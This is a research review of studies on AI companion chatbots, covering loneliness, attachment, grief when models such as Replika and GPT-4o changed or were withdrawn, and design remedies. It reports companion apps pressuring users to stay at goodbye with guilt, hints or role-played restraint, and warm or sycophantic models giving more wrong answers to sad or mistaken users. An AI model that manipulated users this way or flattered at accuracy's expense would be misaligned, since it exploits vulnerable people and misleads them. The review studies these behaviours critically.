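Using a chatbot by choice for a year may affect people differently than a month of assigned use. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed adults in four Western countries over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which were four months apart, and that between 26% and 30% in each survey had recently used a chatbot socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

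People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People whose social use of chatbots had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later, but this second result depended on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and steadier measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted lower connection. Chatbots might affect the feeling of isolation without affecting a person's wider social life. The single-question result could also be a fluke, because the analyses were exploratory and answers to one question tend to be noisy.

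Repeated surveys can rule out some explanations that a single survey can't. Suppose two men are equally isolated in January, and only one of them talks to a chatbot. If he is more isolated than the other man in May, his isolation in January can't be the whole reason. But another change in his life might explain both the chatting and the isolation. Folk and Dunn found that several upheavals, including moving house, breakups and new babies, did not predict more chatbot use, but they could not ask about every possible change. For this reason, Folk cautioned 404 Media against calling the pattern a "spiral", though he compared chatbots to "social junk food".

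*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and by the second survey they used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves.

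Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The link ran through continued use, as people who were still heavily engaged at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for how well they had felt at the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to displacement, in which the app takes the time or the role of contact with people. More intensive users did spend less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives

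path through in-person contact = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

One standard deviation more chatbot use went with well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced in-person contact. Saying "mainly" through reduced contact seems too strong, because the link that remained after allowing for contact was about three times as large, at −0.06. That link fell just short of statistical significance, which doesn't show that it is zero. Zhang and colleagues also measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time, in the second survey, so the loss of contact or well-being could have come before the heavy chatting. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer that survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

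A second paper from the same Stanford University group, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with few friends and pressing troubles would probably have low well-being without an AI companion too, so the headline's "may worsen" goes further than a comparison of users allows.

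### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by taking AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day.

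The one-day group served as the comparison. Because its members also gave up AI, they had less reason to see themselves as a control group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants answered long surveys before, during and after the two weeks, and short daily ones about whom they had seen and what they had done. The table gives the effect of the longer break from AI in standard deviations.

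| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |

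A fall of 0.10 would make a typical person less lonely than about 54% of people, instead of 50%. Few people would notice such a change in themselves. If the test was two-sided, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. Mood and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly.

People who gave up AI for two weeks gradually socialised more. Their average time spent with others over the two weeks did not differ significantly from the other group's, but the gap widened significantly from day to day. In their own words, 41.5% of those who gave up AI described better social interactions, 42.3% noticed little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

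Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore supports the idea that chatbots displace everyday contact, as when someone asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of phoning her mother, but it provides little evidence about emotional reliance. People who depended on a chatbot for comfort were probably less willing to give it up for $40 a week, so they would have been less likely to take part.

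One result doesn't fit the displacement explanation well. If AI use replaces time with other people, the heaviest daily users should benefit most from stopping, but the effect of stopping didn't depend on daily use. People who had opened their ChatGPT accounts earlier did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of a person's routines over the years. This is possible, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

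Unequal dropout is a bigger worry. In the two-week group 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group, probably because the bonus for complying was $80 in one and $5.71 in the other. Busy, sociable people may have stayed for $80 and left for $5.71, which would make the one-day group look lonelier than it really was. The extra dropouts amount to 11.6% of that group, so to produce the whole effect they would have had to differ from the rest by

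0.10 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 0.86 standard deviations

The analysis compared changes since the first survey, so it would not be enough for them to have been less lonely all along. Their loneliness would have had to fall about 0.86 standard deviations more than other people's within two weeks, which seems unlikely. The researchers also reweighted the results to allow for dropout and got similar estimates. Some participants cheated, including about 19% of those who finished in the two-week group, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

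The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, although only 442 people answered that survey. The group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but account data from those who shared it showed no significant difference. The two-week group may have stayed less lonely because they kept up the contacts they had made. They also knew they had spent two weeks in a study of life without AI, and those who believed the break had brought them closer to other people might have reported less loneliness for that reason.

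### A listener who always agrees

A chatbot could also affect relationships without reducing the time people spend together, by making friends seem less understanding in comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed whatever users thought with a neutral version that offered several perspectives. A second step removed any leftover praise from the neutral version's replies.

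In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions and then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, relative or partner. After the flattering version, they expected that making that person understand would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The title's claim about effort is based on what people expected after a single chat, and nobody measured whether they later had the conversation or how much effort it took.

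A longer experiment assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or argumentative AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before, so lost time with people can't explain the difference. They also did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI. The gap in favor of humans was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 among people with the neutral AI.

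Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their mediation analysis is consistent with that idea but can't confirm it, because they didn't randomly assign how understood each person felt. They also tested a rival explanation, that a flattering AI turns people against whomever they are complaining about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more.

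The topics may have enlarged the effect, because the researchers chose situations where flattery and neutral advice differ most, in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The reported loss of satisfaction is also relative to a neutral AI, which many people would not choose. When 500 others tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. They did not rate its advice as more useful.

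Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes a study in which students read about a chatbot and imagined using it. Those who read about an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but less interest in seeing people than those who read about a robotic one. These answers show what the students expected such a chatbot to do to them, so they are only indirect evidence of the same trade-off.

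### When there is nobody else

An average effect on ordinary adults may not apply to someone with no one to call. A retired widower who rarely speaks to anyone has little human contact for a chatbot to displace. The relief that De Freitas measured may be worth having every evening even if it is gone by morning, just as a painkiller is worth taking though it wears off. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist whom Osmonbekov quotes, thinks chatbots can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

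Some evidence from older people is encouraging. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 168 used AI for company. On a short loneliness scale that normally runs from 3 to 9, these users scored 1.2 points lower than comparable non-users. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few family and friends to rely on and 0.7 points among those with more.

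In this single survey, chatbot users in Guangzhou were less lonely than non-users. Folk and Dunn found that lonely people seek out chatbots, but that would make users lonelier than non-users, so it doesn't explain the difference. However, people whom AI failed to comfort may have stopped using it and been counted as non-users. Among users, those who scored one point higher on emotional dependence scored 0.75 points higher on loneliness on average. Either dependence makes people lonelier or the loneliest users come to depend on AI most.

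The Guangzhou result also conflicts with the Stanford finding that people with small networks had lower well-being when they sought support from a companion chatbot. Both could be accurate. A grandmother whose friends have died and a 20-year-old who is frightened of other students both lack company, but the student has more to lose by staying in. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot also reported a decline in loneliness. The decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, since loneliness also fell among De Freitas's participants who only answered questions.

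Students have reported larger benefits. In the survey of student Replika users, most of whom felt supported by the app, 3% said it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. De Freitas cites this figure, along with a six-week trial in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. People can be wrong about what stopped them from attempting suicide, and the survey had no comparison group. But if even a few of those students were right, the app's most important effect would barely show up in an average change in loneliness. The six-week trial is better evidence of a lasting benefit. It also suggests that a chatbot's purpose may matter, since its companion was designed to improve well-being, while the French participants could talk to any AI tool about anything personal.

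People can also feel cared for by an AI and still be lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as an instrument to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People with closer bonds felt a much stronger sense of care and belonging within the relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness in general. A user's report that her companion makes her feel cared for is therefore compatible with a study in which companion users were no less lonely.

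De Freitas objects that the main studies of whether AI replaces human contact did not include a comparison with people who used no AI. The deactivation experiment has since provided that comparison for people who use chatbots for practical tasks, and the French trial compared people who took up daily personal chats with people who carried on as usual. Neither focused on isolated people, whose realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a volunteer rather than a circle of friends. De Freitas and colleagues mention a four-week programme in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. A trial that randomly assigned isolated people to such calls, a companion chatbot or neither would show how much of the callers' benefit a chatbot can provide, and whether the chatbot's benefit lasts until the next day.

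## What happens when a chatbot changes or is withdrawn?

Distress at separation is one of the four marks of attachment, but few studies separate people from a chatbot they already use. The deactivation experiment did, though its volunteers were willing to take a break for money and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. In Kirk's main trial, people grew sadder about their conversations ending and many said goodbye, but they had used the chatbot for only a month. When a company alters or closes a chatbot, it can separate people from a companion they have had for several years, whether or not they want to leave. These changes are also useful to researchers because their timing doesn't depend on how each user feels, whereas someone who quits an app may already have lost interest in it.

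### Replika's update of February 2023

The companion app Replika sold its subscribers erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed the feature worldwide. Companions now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

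*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) argues that users reacted this way because they felt the original companion was gone, even though the app still opened. The paper calls this identity discontinuity. The idea draws on research into how people judge whether someone with a degenerative brain disease is still the same person, which found that a change of moral character or personality matters more than a loss of memory. A companion that has turned cold could therefore seem like a different one, even if it still remembers the user's birthday.

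In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the team later compared Replika's update with the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

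Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas warned that the study counted words such as "depressed" and did not assess anyone clinically.

The percentages describe a forum's mood, which can change without any regular member becoming unhappier. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 130 of them negative. If the next month brings the same 1,000 posts and 403 extra complaints, then

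negative share = (130 + 403) ÷ (1,000 + 403) ≈ 38%

The extra complaints could come from a few dozen furious people or from hundreds who rarely post. Some of these people may also have been angry about the money they had spent more than grieving the loss of a partner, since a lifetime subscription to Replika cost $299.99.

The larger rise on the Replika forum fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the two events differed in other ways. Luka took seven weeks to restore the old companions. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, so they had access to it for most of the 30 days after the ChatGPT update.

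### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model after 451 days. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Began making GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o |
| 12 August 2025 | Put GPT-4o back on the menu for all paying users |
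| 15 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too reserved |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access, in custom chatbots for business and education customers |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without a notice period, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and by 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to let Plus subscribers keep the model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, he promised "plenty of notice" if it ever left again. Users got 15 days' notice when it did. OpenAI later set notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for another model, o3 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

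OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users it had reported in October, about 800,000 people still chose the model daily. The percentage may understate GPT-4o's popularity among those who could select it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

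OpenAI had meant to reduce some of what users missed about GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

### A personality, a tool or a record

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Of these, 309 expressed only attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 99 expressed only reliance on it as a tool, and 93 expressed both. The other two thirds expressed neither.

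Many of the attached users mourned a particular personality. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called theirs "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid" and regretted not having said goodbye. Those who missed a tool described disrupted routines. One creative professional said their business suffered when the model was withdrawn without notice. Others objected mainly to losing their choice of model. Posts that mentioned losing this choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief.

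Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted them, and 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its removal. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
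| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

A record of oneself seems to have mattered least, and even the 11.4% includes people who valued help with work or study. But OpenAI had removed the model without deleting anyone's conversations, so users still had the record. People also object when a company removes it. When the companion app Chai hid messages older than 14 days as an experiment, users complained that they could no longer revisit and resume earlier conversations.

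People's actions afterward also suggest what they think they have lost. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Recreating a companion makes sense if it is a character that someone can describe to a new model. But Rui's user would accept no other model. Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere, and only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives.

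*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was "an attachment-driven grief reaction" rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This explanation leaves out the people who missed a working tool, and grief can also be a response to a real change. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too reserved.

None of these counts shows how a typical user felt. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, both less than 1% of the 800,000 people who may still have been choosing GPT-4o each day. People content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and some heartbroken users may have told nobody. The protesters also had a practical reason to describe their feelings strongly, because they wanted OpenAI to reverse its decision, which it did in August.

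### Grief without dependence

People grieve for things they do not depend on. A regular at a pub that closes may be miserable for a week and then drink somewhere else. A sad post on the day of an update therefore does not show that the user is emotionally dependent on the chatbot or that their use is problematic. People can also rely on a chatbot without an emotional bond, as when they need GPT-4o for work, which Lai calls "instrumental dependency".

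*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who played a prince protected by a female knight in a chat app. He noticed that he was thinking about that world constantly, so he uninstalled the app, and then felt empty and broken. He grieved even though he didn't believe the knight was real, writing, "I know she was just lines of code." His use may have been getting out of hand, but he was able to stop.

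The researchers studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities. People who grieved intensely tended to see their companion as very humanlike. Those who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Choosing to end it may have helped them, but people who choose to leave are also more likely to be ready for the relationship to end.

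### Comparing many disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns across 30 chatbot changes and withdrawals on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model, and the rest included tighter content filters and limits on chatting. In 20 of the 30 cases, the company didn't warn users adequately, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Half of the cases had a safety or regulatory reason.

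For 19 of the events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software estimated what share of each day's messages expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of grief-related words. The statistical model then separated each day's level into parts:

expected level = usual level + existing trend + background changes + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

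Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa provided a baseline for background changes. If anxiety rose everywhere because of an election, for instance, that rise would not count as an effect of the chatbot.

On average, anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the emotional intensity of grief-related language jumped when a disruption began. Several jumps were larger when the change removed something that supported the relationship, such as access to a model or to romantic conversation, and when the company offered no help with the transition.

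The control forums make this stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison, but the choice of events inflates the average. Do and colleagues included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, unless users lost access entirely, so the result doesn't describe updates in general. The software was also trained to recognise suicidal language using posts from a forum for people in crisis, and it might wrongly classify a post as suicidal if it said that an update had "killed" someone's companion. The findings about what makes a disruption worse are based on 19 events, at most eight of which left the relationship's supports in place.

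It is unclear how much a warning helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when warned that an immersive AI interaction would end, and the warning helped more attached people most. The two withdrawals of GPT-4o seem to suggest otherwise, since posting in Wu's study peaked around the announced retirement in February, not the sudden removal in August. But the second withdrawal was final, and protesters had had six months to organise by then.

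### Discontinuation effects in mental health apps

Losing a chatbot could be more serious for people who use it as treatment. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, propose a name for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI mental health service suddenly ends or gets worse. They attribute these effects to the loss of what felt like a supportive relationship and distinguish them from addiction and withdrawal. They use the term "zombie AI" for a system that remains available after its personality or responsiveness has changed substantially.

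Their classification depends on whether the developer planned the change and whether users knew about it.

| | Users warned | Users not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Scheduled end with gradual tapering | Update that silently changes behaviour |
| Unplanned | Security incident with brief notice | Sudden insolvency or server failure |

By this scheme, GPT-4o's first removal was planned but unannounced, and its retirement was planned and announced.

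Kelly and colleagues base the concept on argument rather than new data, mainly on an analogy with psychotherapy, where therapists normally prepare clients for the end of treatment. In one interview-based study, clients who had agreed to finish found the ending natural, while those whose counsellor ended the treatment were more often disappointed and worried. The analogy is imperfect, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, because a therapist negotiates the ending and has professional duties, whereas a chatbot may disappear because a grant has run out.

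The closest thing to direct evidence that Kelly and colleagues cite is a study of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, in which some users' depressive symptoms returned after it stopped. They caution that returning symptoms can have several causes. A man might score 15 on a depression scale before using an app and 9 while using it. If he returns to 15 when it closes, he may only have lost the app's benefit. A score of 19 would suggest that the loss itself had hurt him, but only if similar people who never had the app stayed near 15 over the same months.

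## What can limit harmful dependence, and at what cost?

Developers decide how warm a chatbot is, whether it claims to have feelings and how it replies when someone wants to leave. They have commercial reasons to prefer what keeps people talking, so most remedies for harmful dependence require someone to give up money, comfort or freedom.

### Why a company might want people to stay

Developers often train models on users' ratings of single replies, which reflect how a reply feels in the moment. Kirk and colleagues found that part of people's early enthusiasm for a warm chatbot faded within a month. A company that relies on these ratings may therefore make its model warmer than people would want in the long run.

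Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, argue that all three reward longer use. The link between use and revenue is closest for advertising. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, and heavy users cost more to serve, so a subscription business mainly needs people not to cancel. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes features that may encourage dependence, such as new abilities that users unlock by chatting more often and bots that seem to need a daily visit. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, accuse companion apps of exploiting loneliness, though they accept that the apps can offer cheap and accessible support.

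### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of chatbot conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. To see how companion apps respond, they had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers checked each reply to the farewell for emotional pressure to stay.

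| App | Replies that applied emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and 31.2% with it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting that there was more to tell, and role-playing physical restraint.

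The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but software wrote the user's side of every chat. It is also unclear how many of the replies reflect a company's plan to keep people online. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character may block the door because its creator described it as a possessive boyfriend. Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let users leave when they say goodbye.

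De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| The companion's reply | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app |
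|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. The hint worked best, increasing the number of messages about sixteenfold according to the table (up to 14 times according to the abstract). The ratio is large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The hint kept people for another 82 seconds, and they had to ask if they wanted to know what the "one more thing" was.

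In a replication with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious but did not change their expected enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 chats in which people had kept writing after one of the tactics. In 75.4% of these, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they replied politely. However, the study had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have strongly wanted to leave.

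The last column of the table suggests that competition won't remove the problem. Readers disliked the begging and the grabbed arm, but the hint made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. A company that looked only at cancellations would drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. None of these experiments measured dependence. An extra 82 seconds every night would add up to about eight hours a year, but regular users might soon learn to ignore the trick.

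### A cooler manner and fewer claimed feelings

A developer can make a chatbot less like a person by removing jokes, personal stories and signs of affection. In Kirk's trial, the best test of this approach, colder models produced somewhat less attachment than warm ones, and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. But people confided in all the models, including the colder ones. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all levels of warmth, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5.

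A chatbot with a cooler manner also gives users less comfort. In De Freitas's earlier experiment, a caring companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as a formal assistant running on the same model. If only one developer makes its chatbot cooler, its most attached users may switch to a warmer competitor, which would leave them no less dependent.

A narrower rule would stop a chatbot from claiming feelings but let it respond kindly to the user's feelings. It could write "That sounds like a lonely weekend" but not "I missed you all weekend." Researchers could check compliance with an automated test of human-like wording over several turns. The benefit is less certain, because the main experiments changed several things at once. Kirk's steering altered jokes, personal investment and flattery as well as claimed feelings. The honest chatbot that adolescents tended to reject was also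 stiff.

Such a rule might leave much of the impression of a mind intact, because fluent replies also contribute to it. Freire and colleagues point out that even an ordinary sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the software as a speaker. The rule would also interfere with fiction, such as when someone wants an adventure with a loyal knight but the knight must keep denying that she is loyal.

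### Warmth and accuracy

A warm manner may also make chatbots less accurate and more sycophantic, which strengthens the case for restraint. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in that style, and gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

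The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong across the tests. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on questions about medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. This gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken opinion to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models, in percentage points |
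|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract puts the increase higher, at 10 to 30 points. Accuracy fell most when users sounded sad, and distressed people are more likely to bring their troubles to a chatbot. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one may describe coughing as an interesting response.

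The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most warm models did as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style performed about as well as the originals or better. This suggests the warm style caused the errors, though the cold and warm texts may have differed in other ways.

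Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and that models learn the two habits together. If so, a developer could separate them by training on warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, or by rewarding both warmth and accuracy. A reply can be both warm and accurate, as in "That must have been terrifying, but coughing won't stop a heart attack, so call an ambulance." Giving models written instructions to be warm caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training them to be warm, which suggests that the size of the trade-off depends on the method.

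All five models are now old, and leading developers use more elaborate training than this experiment did, though small companion companies may well use similarly simple training. The lesson for any developer is to retest accuracy after changing a model's personality, and to include users who are upset or mistaken, since standard tests would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

### Breaks and other people

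A chatbot could also suggest that its user take a break or talk to someone. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes regular prompts to discuss the same worry with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. It also proposes limiting memory between emotional conversations, because it argues that memory speeds up attachment. The trials by Kirk and by Akbulut found little evidence of that, so limiting memory would make chatbots less useful for a doubtful benefit.

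The evidence for breaks is indirect. People became slightly less lonely in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but the researchers paid them to stop using AI and blocked their access. A pop-up with the text "Time for a break?" doesn't enforce a break, and people may click it away as they do cookie notices. Advice to call a friend may also hurt people who have no friend to call.

Timing matters because a prompt in every long chat would mostly interrupt people using the chatbot for something other than emotional support. Shi and colleagues found that when participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial could talk about anything, only 9.6% of their conversations were mainly for emotional support, compared with 43.1% among people assigned personal topics.

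Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend graduated responses to patterns that recur and combine, such as growing distress together with withdrawal from other people. Their own data show why one sign isn't enough. At least one behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 72 of their 114 conversations, and observable harm in 12. Even if all 12 harmful conversations were among the 72,

share of prompted conversations with observable harm = 12 ÷ 72 ≈ 17%

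so at least five prompts out of six would go to conversations without visible harm. Waiting for a pattern would reduce these false alarms, but the company would have to monitor intimate conversations over weeks, which some users would find worse than the prompts.

### Reminders that it is an AI

Regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human are meant to weaken attachment by correcting users who think it is. They can help those users, but most companion users already know they are talking to an AI. People can still feel heard when they read replies labelled as AI-written, though less than they would without the label.

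UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to increase closeness. For isolated people, a reminder may also spoil the one source of support that helps, and Laestadius warns that it could make them feel "even more alone".

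Their most serious concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo suggests that reminding someone that their companion doesn't exist in this reality might lead them to think of leaving this reality to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The message shows that the idea can occur to someone in crisis, but not that a reminder prompted it or how often reminders would.

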